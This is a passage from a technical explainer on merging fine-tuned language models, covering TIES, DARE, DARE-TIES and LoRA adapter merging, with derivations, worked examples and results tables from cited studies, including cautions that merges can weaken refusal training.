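| T5-base | 73.2 | 73.9 | 83.6 |
| T5-large | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 93.5 |

TIES scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than task arithmetic and 7.5 to 11.2 points lower than joint training. Settling sign conflicts therefore recovered some of the performance lost in merging, but on T5-base it closed less than a tenth of the gap between task arithmetic and joint training.

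The result on T5-base also depended on tuning. In a second comparison, meant for users without held-out data, the team fixed the settings at λ = 0.4 for task arithmetic and k = 20% with λ = 1 for TIES. Task arithmetic still scored 73.2, but TIES dropped to 69.7. On T5-large and the image models, TIES kept its lead even with the fixed settings. TIES may therefore not beat task arithmetic for a user who can't test on the parents' tasks.

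### What each step contributes

Yadav and colleagues removed the steps of TIES one at a time and scored the resulting merges on validation data. On T5-base, full TIES scored 74.5. The score fell to 73.0 without trimming, 73.1 without the sign election, 72.6 when the average included the trimmed zeros, and 72.0 when λ was fixed at 1. Every step helped, but tuning λ, a setting that task arithmetic also has, helped most.

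They repeated the test on T0-3B, a language model with three billion weights, using fine-tunes made with (IA)³, a method that trains only a small set of scaling numbers. Full TIES scored 70.7, and removing the trimming step lowered that only to 70.6. Fixing λ at 1 lowered it by 5.2 points.

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) ran a similar test on Laya, a model with 421 million weights that picks an answer from a list and never writes text. They merged four specialists, including one trained to ignore instructions planted in its input and one trained on long, padded documents. They then measured how much of each specialist's gain over an ordinary fine-tune the merge kept. Plain averaging kept 52%, trimming alone 31%, sign election alone 59% and full TIES 64%. The poor result for trimming alone fits the arithmetic, since trimming by itself only removes changes, and the benefit comes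 from leaving the resulting zeros out of the average.

The 12-point lead of TIES over averaging in this test is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 50 to 76 for TIES and 38 to 64 for averaging, and replacing one specialist with a copy trained with a different random seed moved the figure for averaging by up to 8 points. The specialists also shared most of their training data, and their large changes agreed in sign 88% of the time, so TIES had unusually few conflicts to settle. On customer tickets that mixed several languages, a kind of text none of the models had trained on, averaging stayed within 2.6 points of the ordinary fine-tune, while a group of merges with λ = 1 that included TIES lost up to 7.7 points.

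Yadav and colleagues measured how much TIES loses by electing the wrong signs. They trained one model on all eleven tasks jointly, using (IA)³ on T0-3B, and took the sign of each of its changes as correct. They then ran TIES on the eleven separate models with these signs in place of the elected ones. The score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, against 73.1 for the jointly trained model. This isn't a practical way to merge, because anyone who has the joint model doesn't need the merge. But it shows that most of the gap between TIES and joint training in this case came from the signs, not the sizes of the changes.

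### Why larger changes win the vote

The sign election adds up the sizes of the changes, but size is an imperfect guide to importance. A higher learning rate or a longer training run makes a parent's changes larger, even if the task doesn't require larger changes. Two parents that learned their tasks equally well could also have changes of different sizes because they trained on different amounts of data.

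Trimming makes this imbalance worse, even though every parent keeps the same share of its entries. It ranks each parent's changes only against that parent's other changes, while the election compares their sizes across parents. Suppose the entries of two task vectors, A and B, are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, with B's standard deviation twice A's. Without trimming, B would have the larger entry in about 70% of conflicts. With k = 20%, B's smallest surviving entry is 2.56 times A's standard deviation, and only about 5% of A's surviving entries are that large. B therefore has the larger entry in at least 95% of the conflicts between surviving entries. Real task vectors don't exactly follow normal distributions, but the effect doesn't depend on the precise shape.

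Song and Zheng point out that large differences in the size of the changes can let some tasks dominate a merge even where the signs agree. If A raised a weight by 0.05 and B raised it by 0.45, TIES sets the change to 0.25, five times A's own change.

With only two parents, the sign election in TIES keeps the larger entry at every surviving conflict and discards the other, as McClendon (2026) notes in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. He fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the easy and the medium tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and their signs agreed about as often as expected by chance. TIES therefore made what McClendon calls an arbitrary choice at roughly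 half of the positions where both changes survived.

In his tests, this did no visible harm. The TIES merge, a merge by another method and a model trained jointly on both sets of tasks each completed 12% to 16% of 168 test tasks, compared with 6.6% for the base model, and no difference among the three was statistically significant. But 63 of the tasks were too hard for nearly every model, and the two merges differed by a net one task. A test of this size could easily miss a moderate loss.

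The vote matters more often for some parents than for others. *PACT* (2026), which studies models that question and diagnose patients, tracked several branches of one model as they trained separately. At a density of 0.5, the share of surviving positions where at least one branch disagreed with the elected sign rose from 19.8% to 38.0% during training, and the average cosine between the branches' task vectors fell from 0.61 to 0.18. When the branches periodically returned to a common set of weights during training, the conflict rate ended at 0.38%. This requires control over the training of all the parents.

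The rule ignores what a change is for. If refusal training made small changes to an aligned parent and long training on code made larger changes to the other, the merge keeps the code changes in most conflicts and loses the refusal changes that oppose them. Safety properties can also conflict, with changes that teach refusal overriding changes that teach a model to recognise harm.

A user can give a parent with smaller changes more influence over the sign election by raising its merge weight, provided the program applies weights before the election. Setting each weight in inverse proportion to the length of the parent's task vector would give all parents roughly equal influence. However, a parent's changes may be small because it learned very little, in which case the larger weight would amplify noise.

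### Choosing k and λ

Yadav and colleagues recommend k = 20% and λ = 1 when no held-out data is available. Both values need checking on language models, and the effect of λ is easier to misjudge.

In TIES, λ = 1 is a large step. In the five-weight example, the merged change has a length of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for parent A's task vector, 0.45 for parent B's and 0.32 for the plain average of the two, so TIES moves the model further from the base than either fine-tune did. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 for both parents gives a similar length, 0.64. A comparison between TIES at λ = 1 and a plain average therefore involves a difference in step size as well as in method.

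Trimming, by contrast, sets entries to zero, which *MAGIC* (2025) describes as shortening a task vector and so weakening its effect on the model. The vector shortens less than the number of discarded entries suggests, because the large entries account for most of its length. If the entries followed a bell curve, the top 20% would keep about 81% of the length and the top 10% about 66%. A user who lowers k may need to raise λ somewhat to compensate.

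The in-the-wild study provides the most detailed evidence on recent language models. It merged all twelve fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion weights. Accuracy under TIES fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, at every density the team tried, while the merged task vector grew longer. Over the same range, λ had little effect on task arithmetic. The team attributes this to MergeKit dividing the sum of the task vectors by the total merge weight. Because the twelve vectors were nearly at right angles, most of their changes cancelled in the average, leaving little for λ to multiply. When the team switched this division off, task arithmetic became sensitive to λ as well. They suspect that TIES prevents the cancelling by removing small and opposing entries and keeping large changes that add up.

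Yadav and colleagues had found the reverse on T5-base, where TIES was less sensitive to λ than task arithmetic. The two results are compatible because their version of task arithmetic summed the changes without dividing.

Density had a less regular effect in the in-the-wild study, where accuracy was best when k was very low or very high and clearly worse in between. The team chose λ = 0.1 and the top 10% of changes, excluding densities near 100% because they wanted to test the trimming. These settings are hard to recommend for general use. On average, only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes scored above their own base model on the study's benchmarks, so any setting that kept the merge close to the base would have looked good. Under the formula in the paper, a change that survived in just one of the twelve parents would enter the merged model at 0.1/12, or less than 1% of its original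 size, which is far too little for someone who wants to add a medical skill to a chat model.

You can test k before merging by trimming each parent's task vector separately, adding it back to the base model at full strength, and scoring the result on that parent's tasks and, for an aligned parent, on harmful requests. If the score drops, k is too low for that parent, and no λ will restore the changes that trimming removed. The 20% figure came from tests on task scores, so it is not evidence that refusal survives trimming equally well.

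The merged model's scores help to identify what went wrong. If the model behaves almost like the base on every parent's task, λ is probably too small. If every score falls, including on general tests that the base passes easily, or if the text becomes repetitive or garbled, λ is probably too large, and λm will often be longer than the parents' task vectors. If one parent's skill survives while another's disappears, this suggests that the sign election favored one parent too heavily. A user can check by counting how often the elected sign matches each parent's sign where the parents conflict. Changing λ doesn't fix this imbalance, because λ scales the result only after the signs are elected.

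The effect of a low λ on safety depends on the base model. If the base is already aligned, as in the in-the-wild study, most of its refusal training stays nearly intact. If the base is only pretrained, a λ of 0.1 shrinks all of an aligned parent's weight changes, including those from refusal training, to a tenth of their size or less.

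## Dropping and rescaling changes with DARE

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", removes changes from each task vector at random, whereas TIES removes the smallest ones. DARE then enlarges the remaining changes to make up for the loss. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2024) introduced it as a step to run on each parent before an ordinary merge.

### The procedure

Write δ for one entry of a parent's task vector and p for the drop rate. DARE treats every entry independently:

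δ̂ = 0, with probability p

δ̂ = δ/(1 − p), with probability 1 − p

At p = 0.9, DARE keeps about one entry in ten and multiplies each kept entry by ten. The pattern of kept and dropped entries is called a mask, and DARE uses a separate mask for each parent.

With p = 0.5, applying DARE to task vector A from the five-weight example, (0.40, −0.05, 0.30, 0.02, −0.20), gives (0.80, 0, 0.60, 0, −0.40) if the random mask keeps entries 1, 3 and 5. TIES kept the same three entries at k = 60% because they were the largest in magnitude, but DARE keeps them here by chance. The opposite mask is equally likely at p = 0.5 and gives (0, −0.10, 0, 0.04, 0), which contains almost nothing of what parent A learned. The average of the two results is exactly A.

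The thinned task vectors are then merged by averaging, task arithmetic or TIES. The combination with TIES, called DARE-TIES, comes in two versions. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), random dropping replaces the trimming step, and the sign election and the averaging of agreeing entries are unchanged. Yu and colleagues instead run all of TIES on the thinned vectors, including the trimming, which then removes mostly zeros.

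Programs usually have users set the density, which for DARE is 1 − p. A user who copies p = 0.9 from a paper into a density field will drop 10% of the changes instead of 90%.

### Expected value and variance

The rescaling keeps the expected value of each entry unchanged:

E[δ̂] = p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ

This is an average over all possible masks, and a merge uses only one mask per parent. The variance shows how far a single draw tends to be from the average:

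E[δ̂²] = (1 − p) · δ²/(1 − p)² = δ²/(1 − p)

Var(δ̂) = δ²/(1 − p) − δ² = δ² p/(1 − p)

| Drop rate p | Multiplier for survivors | Variance | Standard deviation | Typical length of the task vector, original = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | δ² | 1.0 \|δ\| | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9δ² | 3.0 \|δ\| | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99δ² | 9.9 \|δ\| | 10 |

At p = 0.9, the random error in an entry has a standard deviation three times the entry's size. The thinned task vector is about 3.2 times as long as the original, and the cosine between the two is about 0.32. DARE can still work because each of a layer's outputs is a sum over thousands of entries, so many of the errors cancel.

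### Why the errors cancel, and when they don't

One output of a layer is a sum over its n inputs. Write c_j for the part of that output that comes from the change to the weight on input j, which is the change multiplied by the input. Fine-tuning shifts the output by Σc_j. DARE leaves this shift unchanged on average and adds a random error with variance

p/(1 − p) · Σc_j²

Suppose a layer has n = 4,096 inputs and every c_j is the same. The shift grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation of the error grows only in proportion to √n. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation is 3/64, or about 5%, of the shift. At p = 0.99, it is about 16%.

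The contributions in a real layer have mixed signs, so the cancellation helps less. If the signs were random, the shift itself would grow only with √n. The error at p = 0.9 would then be about three times the shift, however wide the layer, and would be harmless only if both were small compared with the output of the base model's weights. Errors also cancel poorly if a few inputs are much larger than the rest, because the sum then depends on whether a few entries were kept.

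Yu and colleagues' argument for DARE covers only the expected value. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, objected that a model gets only one mask, so the size of the error matters as well as its average. They proved a limit on that size which, for p above 0.5, equals the standard deviation given earlier multiplied by √(2 ln(2/γ)), where γ is the chance that the error exceeds the limit. With γ = 5%, this factor is about 2.7. The limit grows with the drop rate and the size of the changes, and DARE fails in practice when either is too large.

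*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead explains DARE through the loss. To a first approximation, altering one weight changes the loss by the size of the alteration times the gradient at that weight. DARE removes a fraction p of the entries and enlarges each of the rest by p/(1 − p) times its value. If the mask is independent of the products of entry and gradient, the removals and enlargements each change the loss by p times the sum of those products over all entries, but with opposite signs, so the loss stays roughly the same.

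According to this account, dropping entries is only one way to change them while keeping the expected value the same. Tang and colleagues instead multiplied the selected entries by a number k and the rest by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which also keeps the expected value. Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed close to its original scores over a range of settings, even with negative k, which reverses the signs of the selected entries. Yadav and colleagues had found that reversing signs ruined a model, but they reversed the largest entries and did not rescale the rest to compensate.

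Another test supported the condition about the mask. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting entries at random gave accuracies of 75.4% to 76.4% across six values of k. Selecting them by the sign of the change gave 74.2% to 76.0%. When the team selected them by the sign of the product of change and gradient, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero for five values of k and to 26.8% for the other. Some of these drops occurred with k above 1, where the first approximation predicts a lower loss, so that approximation can't fully explain them.

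The missing part is curvature. Because DARE draws each entry independently, the next term in the expansion of the expected loss is

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ H_j δ_j²

where H_j measures how sharply the loss curves along weight j. Fine-tuning ends near a low point of its loss, where this sum is normally positive, so the random error raises the loss on average. Doubling every change quadruples the term, and moving from p = 0.9 to p = 0.99 multiplies it by eleven.

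### What random dropping does to conflicts

In task arithmetic, DARE adds random error without removing any interference between parents on average. Yu and colleagues hoped it would reduce interference, since two thinned task vectors rarely overlap. With two parents at p = 0.9, both changes survive at only 1% of positions, exactly one survives at 18%, and neither does at 81%. But each surviving change is multiplied by ten, so the sum of the thinned task vectors, averaged over masks, equals the sum of the original ones, including every cancellation.

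With TIES the result is different, because the election and the averaging respond to which entries are present. Suppose two parents have changes a and b at the same position, a is the larger, and random dropping replaces trimming. Under the original TIES rule, the expected merged change is

a + p·b, if the signs conflict

(a + b)(1 + p)/2, if the signs agree

At p = 0 these are the usual TIES results, a and the average. As p rises towards 1, both approach the plain sum a + b. For the fifth weight in the example, with changes of 0.25 and −0.20, TIES without DARE gives 0.25. With DARE, the expected value is 0.15 at p = 0.5 and 0.07 at p = 0.9, close to the plain sum of 0.05. At high p, if any change to a weight survives, usually only one does, so there is rarely a sign conflict to resolve, and which parent the change comes from is random.

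A high drop rate thus weakens sign election, the main reason for using TIES. It also makes the merged changes larger, because changes with the same sign approach their sum instead of their average, so a λ chosen for TIES may be too large for DARE-TIES. Programs that use other divisors will produce merged changes of a different size.

### The original experiments

Yu and colleagues first applied DARE to single models. In WizardMath-7B, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama 2, they dropped 90% of the changes and compared the embeddings (the lists of numbers that each layer produces for a token) with those of the intact model. The average cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.85 when they dropped half of the changes and 0.68 when they dropped 90%. With only 10% of its changes left and no rescaling, the model is nearly the base model, so the 0.68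 suggests that fine-tuning had changed the embeddings a lot. The high similarity with DARE therefore can't come only from the base weights that both models contain.

Larger models tolerated more dropping. WizardMath-70B still did well at p = 0.99, where the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed. DARE also worked better than keeping only the largest changes in most comparisons, especially at high drop rates.

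Rescaling works only after random dropping. Keeping the largest 30% of the changes in models with seven billion weights gave a GSM8K accuracy of 46.70, and rescaling those changes reduced it to 0.37. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 30% already account for about 58% of the total absolute size of all the changes, so multiplying them by 3.3 brings the total to nearly twice the original. The same rescaling after the trimming step of TIES would also overshoot.

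The best-known DARE merge combined WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions, with WizardMath-13B. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a reference model, MATH contains competition math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short programs.

| | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13B | 67.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 36.59 | 34.00 |
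| WizardMath-13B | – | 64.22 | 14.02 | – | – |
| Task arithmetic | 67.04 | 66.34 | 13.40 | 28.66 | 30.60 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 67.45 | 66.26 | 12.86 | 26.83 | 32.40 |
| TIES | 68.63 | 15.77 | 2.04 | 37.80 | 35.60 |
| DARE-TIES | 68.70 | 36.16 | 4.56 | 36.59 | 37.00 |

The merge with DARE scored 66.26 on GSM8K, slightly below the 66.34 from task arithmetic alone. The paper presents the merge's 3% improvement over the mathematics parent, which scored 64.22, as a success for DARE. Across the five tests, adding DARE to task arithmetic raised two scores and lowered three, all by less than two points, as expected from a method that leaves the merge unchanged on average.

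DARE helped TIES much more on GSM8K, where the score rose from 15.77 to 36.16. Yu and colleagues suggest that trimming had damaged the mathematics skill and that DARE protected it because most of the values trimmed afterward were already zero. Another possible explanation, based on the formulas above, is that random dropping lets some of the losing parent's changes back in where the parents' changes conflict. DARE-TIES still kept little more than half of the mathematics parent's score, while task arithmetic kept all of it.

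In merges of BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller text models, the average effect of DARE across five merging methods ranged from −0.03% to 0.84%. Yu and colleagues also used DARE to make a model with seven billion weights that ranked first in its size class on the Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024. Its average score was 75.49, but one of the models merged to make it had already scored 75.29, so the ranking is weak evidence for DARE.

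### Large changes

DARE depends on the changes being small. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of code. Most of WizardCoder's parameters differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but many differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When they used Llama 2 as the base and dropped just 10% of the changes, the HumanEval score fell from 63.41 to zero. They concluded that DARE works well when changes stay within about 0.002 and may fail otherwise.

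Whether a model is suitable for DARE can therefore depend on the base. Misidentifying the base might only moderately damage an averaged model, but it can ruin a DARE merge. Goddard and colleagues' merge with Meditron, which combined DARE and TIES, had a poor medical score. Long further training could also have contributed to that result, but they did not test this explanation.

Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in MetaMath-llema-7B when they dropped increasing shares of its changes from Llama 2 and scored the resulting models on GSM8K. Its changes average 0.017, compared with 0.0004 to 0.0007 for three other mathematics models.

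| Share dropped | DARE | Keep the largest changes | Keep the largest products of change and input size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| 0.1 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 54.5 |

For a parent like this, choosing by size is clearly safer than choosing at random. The last method, WANDA, needs some text to run through the model because it measures the inputs to each layer.

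### High drop rates and a smaller multiplier

At high drop rates, DARE can also fail on models with small changes. The scores below are GSM8K results from Deng and colleagues, who dropped changes from single models without merging them. DAREx-q is their modified version of DARE. In these tests, it used one multiplier for the whole model, tuned on labelled data.

| Model | Intact | DARE, p = 0.95 | DARE, p = 0.99 | DAREx-q, p = 0.95 | DAREx-q, p = 0.99 |
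|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.32 | 37.30 | 0.00 | 47.20 | 20.20 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.50 | 58.22 | 0.00 | 59.05 | 34.87 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.90 | 47.10 | 0.00 | 49.81 | 35.63 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, fine-tuned on MetaMath data | 42.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 30.70 | 19.17 |

DAREx-q multiplies the survivors by 1/q, where q is larger than 1 − p. The expected change is then too small, but the random error shrinks as well. For a single output, the value of q that minimises the expected squared error is

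q = (1 − p) + p · Σc_j² / (Σc_j)²

If thousands of contributions add up in the same direction, the last term is tiny and the original multiplier is nearly right. If they mostly cancel, q should be much larger. For BERT at p = 0.99, the best values of q were about 0.018 on a grammatical judgement test and 0.033 on a sentiment test, giving multipliers of about 56 and 30 instead of 100.

A user without labelled data can run one batch of text through the intact and the thinned model and choose the q that minimises the difference between their last-layer outputs. DAREx-q did at least as well as DARE at every drop rate that Deng and colleagues examined, but at p = 0.99 the larger models still lost between a third and two thirds of their scores. They also found that penalising large changes during fine-tuning made models much easier to thin, though this doesn't help someone merging models that others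 have already trained.

### Two recent tests on merged models

Khan and colleagues tested the claim about interference on Laya, their small model that picks answers from a list. They added four specialists' task vectors at λ = 1, measuring each vector from an ordinary fine-tune of Laya. The plain sum lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points and kept 42% of the specialists' gains. They had predicted that, if the theory was right, DARE would recover at least 3 of the lost points.

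| Merge of four specialists | Change in general accuracy, points | Specialists' gains kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 1 | −9.0 | 42% |
| DARE, p = 0.5, λ = 1 | −9.6 | 44% |
| DARE, p = 0.9, λ = 1 | −9.5 | 38% |
| p = 0.9 without rescaling, λ = 1 | +0.2 | 22% |
| Plain average, λ = 0.25 | +1.7 | 52% |
| DARE, p = 0.9, λ = 0.25 | +1.5 | 51% |

At both values of λ, merging with DARE gave about the same result as merging without it, as the equal expected values would suggest. Omitting the rescale restored general accuracy, but it also shrinks the expected change to a tenth, as setting λ = 0.1 would. The loss in the plain sum therefore came largely from the size of the step, which a plain average handled better than random dropping did. Laya is small and its specialists were closely related, so a large chat model might behave differently.

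*MEROTUNE* (Faroz, 2026) compared TIES and DARE-TIES by merging two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one for Indonesian and code and the other for Japanese. The merges used MergeKit with a density of 0.5 and equal weights.

| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.611 | 0.43 | 0.536 | 0.539 |
| TIES | 0.553 | 0.42 | 0.442 | 0.508 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.465 | 0.30 | 0.353 | 0.318 |
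| Number of questions | 5,700 | 100 | 450 | 299 |

DARE-TIES did worse than TIES on all four tests. The gap on ARC-Challenge could be chance, since that test had only 100 questions, but the other gaps are too large for that. Faroz didn't expect this result and doesn't identify its cause. In a separate experiment with his own merging method, raising both models' merge weights to 0.7 also cut MMLU to 0.477, so large steps damage this pair of models. At p = 0.5, DARE makes each task vector about 1.4 times as long, which may have done similar damage. His table has only one DARE-TIES merge, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary with the mask.

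### Choosing p and comparing masks

The first check is the size of each parent's changes. If many exceed 0.002, the named base may be wrong or the parent may have had lengthy further training, and DARE is a poor choice. If they are small, p = 0.5 is a cautious starting point. As with k in TIES, you can test p on each parent alone before merging. An aligned parent also needs testing on harmful requests, because Yu et al. and Deng et al. measured only task performance.

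A higher drop rate p does not make the merged model smaller. Dropping changes shrinks the file when someone stores a fine-tune separately as a list of changes. For BERT, Deng and colleagues reduced that file from 417.7 MB to 11.4 MB at p = 0.99. But a merge adds the changes to the base model's weights and saves every weight, including the unchanged ones. A higher drop rate is therefore worth using only if it beats p = 0, the same merge without DARE, on held-out data.

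Each setting also needs to be tested with several masks, which a user gets by changing the random seed. At p = 0.99, Deng and colleagues' BERT model averaged 79.96 on a paraphrase test, with a standard deviation of 6.07 over four runs. In Khan and colleagues' merges at p = 0.5 and λ = 1, the share of the gains kept ranged from 40% to 53% over three masks. At λ = 0.25 the range was only 52% to 53%, because a smaller merge weight shrinks the random error along with the rest of the change.

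Three to five masks are enough to show whether a setting is unstable. If scores differ less between two methods than between two masks, the comparison doesn't favour either method. A user who keeps the best of several masks should record its seed and score that model again on new questions, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Safety results for one mask don't apply to another, because each mask produces a different model.

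## Merging LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form. For every weight matrix W_0 that it adapts, the change is

ΔW = sBA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. The rank of ΔW is therefore at most r, so it responds to at most r independent directions in the layer's input. *FraQ* (2026) gives the scaling factor s as α/r, where α is a setting the developer chooses before training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full ΔW.

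People use "merging" to mean either folding an adapter into its base model or combining several adapters into one. Folding computes W_0 + sBA and saves the result as an ordinary model, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes a function for this, `merge_and_unload()`. Apart from rounding, the folded model behaves as the base did with the adapter attached. Adapters can interfere with each other when they are combined, which PEFT does with a separate function, `add_weighted_adapter()`. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, one combined adapter runs faster than several active ones.

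A user can also fold each adapter into its own copy of the base model and merge the copies with MergeKit. This takes more disk space, but every method then operates on the full weight changes.

### Averaging the factors is not averaging the changes

Averaging the B matrices, averaging the A matrices and multiplying the results looks like a cheap way to average two adapters. With the same s for both, and leaving it out for now, this gives

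(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2)/4 = (B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)/4

The average of the two adapters' changes is (B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)/2. Averaging the A and B matrices separately gives B_1A_1 and B_2A_2 half the weight they should have and adds two cross terms, B_1A_2 and B_2A_1. In an adapter, A turns the layer's input into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. Training fitted B_1 to the numbers from A_1, not to those from A_2. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they match no adapter that anyone trained.

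The problem grows with the number of adapters. The expansion in *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) divides every product by m² for m adapters. With eight adapters, the expansion has 8 matched products, each an eighth of its proper size, and 56 cross terms.

A rank-1 example shows the effect. Let B_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ, A_1 = (1, 0), B_2 = (0, 1)ᵀ and A_2 = (0, 1). Adapter 1 then maps the first input to the first output, and adapter 2 maps the second input to the second output.

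| | Row 1, column 1 | Row 1, column 2 | Row 2, column 1 | Row 2, column 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapter 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | s | 1 |
| Average of the changes | 0.5s | 0 | 0 | 0.5s | 2 |
| Product of the averaged factors | 0.25s | 0.25s | 0.25s | 0.25s | 1 |

Averaging the adapters' factors separately sends half of each input's effect to the wrong output. The true average has rank 2, so a rank-1 adapter can't store it.

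The cross terms also depend on the signs of the factors, which are arbitrary because reversing every sign in both B and A leaves BA unchanged. If two adapters differ only by this reversal, they make identical changes to the model, but their factors average to zero and the merged adapter makes no change.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) advises against merging A and B separately. Some federated learning systems, in which hospitals or phones train on their own data and a server combines the results, still average them separately because the small factors take little bandwidth to send. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) makes the result exact by adding the difference between the average of the products BA and the product of the averaged B and A to the frozen base weights.

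### The options in PEFT

Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes the choices that `add_weighted_adapter()` offers. Here r is the rank of the input adapters.

| Option | What PEFT computes | Exact weighted sum of the changes? | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `linear` | Weighted sums of the A matrices and of the B matrices | No, it adds cross terms | r |
| `cat` | Factors joined end to end | Yes | Sum of the input ranks |
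| `svd` | Sum of the full changes, cut back to a low rank | Only if the chosen rank is high enough | Chosen by the user; by default the largest input rank |
| `magnitude_prune`, `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties` | Trimming or dropping on A and B, then a combination of the factors | No | r |
| The same four names with `_svd` added | Trimming or dropping on the full changes, a combination, then a cut to a low rank | No | As for `svd` |

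The `linear` option multiplies each factor by the square root of the adapter's weight times its scaling factor. This restores the matched products to full size but also enlarges the cross terms. With weights of 0.5 in the rank-one case, all four entries become 0.5s, which is correct only for the two on the diagonal.

The `cat` option avoids cross terms by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices, so that each B meets only its own A:

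[w_1s_1B_1  w_2s_2B_2] multiplied by [A_1; A_2] = w_1s_1B_1A_1 + w_2s_2B_2A_2

Here w_1 and w_2 are the merge weights. Merging two rank-16 adapters produces one of rank 32, and merging many adapters can run out of memory.

The `svd` option forms the same sum in a full matrix, then applies singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. PEFT keeps the largest pieces. In the example, the two pieces are equally large, so a cut to rank 1 loses half of the merge. Real adapters may lose much less. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reports that such a cut kept 94.6% of the singular-value energy, a measure of how much of the change survives. However, those adapters repeatedly restarted from shared weights during training, so they probably had more in common than adapters from unrelated developers.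 AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of another library, describes the same calculation, in which the user sets the rank.

Hugging Face recommends starting with `cat`, then trying `linear`, `magnitude_prune` and `dare_linear`. It bases this advice on sample outputs, including generated images, and gives no benchmark scores.

### Where trimming and dropping act

TIES and DARE remove entries from a task vector. When PEFT applies them to A and B separately, the effect on the full change sBA is different. For example, if B = (0.1, 1)ᵀ, A = (4, 0.2) and s = 1, the full change has rows (0.4, 0.02) and (4, 0.2). Keeping the larger half of its entries preserves 4 and 0.4. Keeping the larger half of each factor preserves only the 4, because the 0.4 depends on the 0.1 in B, which is removed.

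At higher ranks, trimming the factors creates very few zeros in the weight change ΔW. With rank 16, each entry of ΔW is the sum of 16 products, so if half of the entries in each factor survived at unrelated positions, about 99% of the entries in ΔW would still be non-zero. The sign election is affected more, because reversing the signs in both factors flips all of an adapter's votes but leaves ΔW unchanged. Applying TIES to the factors therefore resolves sign conflicts that may not exist in the weight changes themselves.

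DARE keeps the correct expected value for a single adapter even on the factors, but with more noise. A product of one entry from B and one from A survives only if DARE keeps both, and its variance is

(ba)² [1/(1 − p)² − 1]

At p = 0.5, this variance is three times what dropping the same share of the full change would cause. At p = 0.9, it is eleven times as large, equal to the variance from a drop rate of 0.99 on the full change. Each dropped entry also removes part of every entry in a row or column of ΔW, so the errors are less independent and may cancel less. Hugging Face found that densities of 0.7 to 0.8 worked better for `dare_linear`, and that `dare_ties` did not give good results.

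The `_svd` versions trim or drop entries in the full weight change, as in TIES and DARE. They then reduce the result to a low rank, which alters it, because a matrix with zeros at scattered positions usually has a high rank. To get exactly what TIES or DARE computes, a user has to fold each adapter into a copy of the base model before merging, then save the full merged model.

### Whether adapters merge worse than full fine-tunes

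Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues studied why merging methods that worked on full fine-tunes did poorly on adapters in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024). They used the eight image tasks from Ilharco and colleagues' work and compared the outputs produced by each model's fine-tuning change alone. These outputs were very similar across full fine-tunes but much less similar across adapters. They suspect that the low rank is responsible, since each adapter can use only a few directions and training fits those to the adapter's own data.

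They also show that a merge can fail even when the task vectors are at right angles. Suppose two networks compute W_2 · ReLU(W_1 · x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both have W_2 = 1, but the first has W_1 = 1 and responds only to positive inputs, while the second has W_1 = −1 and responds only to negative ones. If the base model's weights are all zero, the task vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are at right angles. Adding them gives W_1 = 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

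Their method, KnOTS, places the adapters' full changes side by side and decomposes them together:

[ΔW_1  ΔW_2  …  ΔW_n] = UΣ[V_1ᵀ  V_2ᵀ  …  V_nᵀ]

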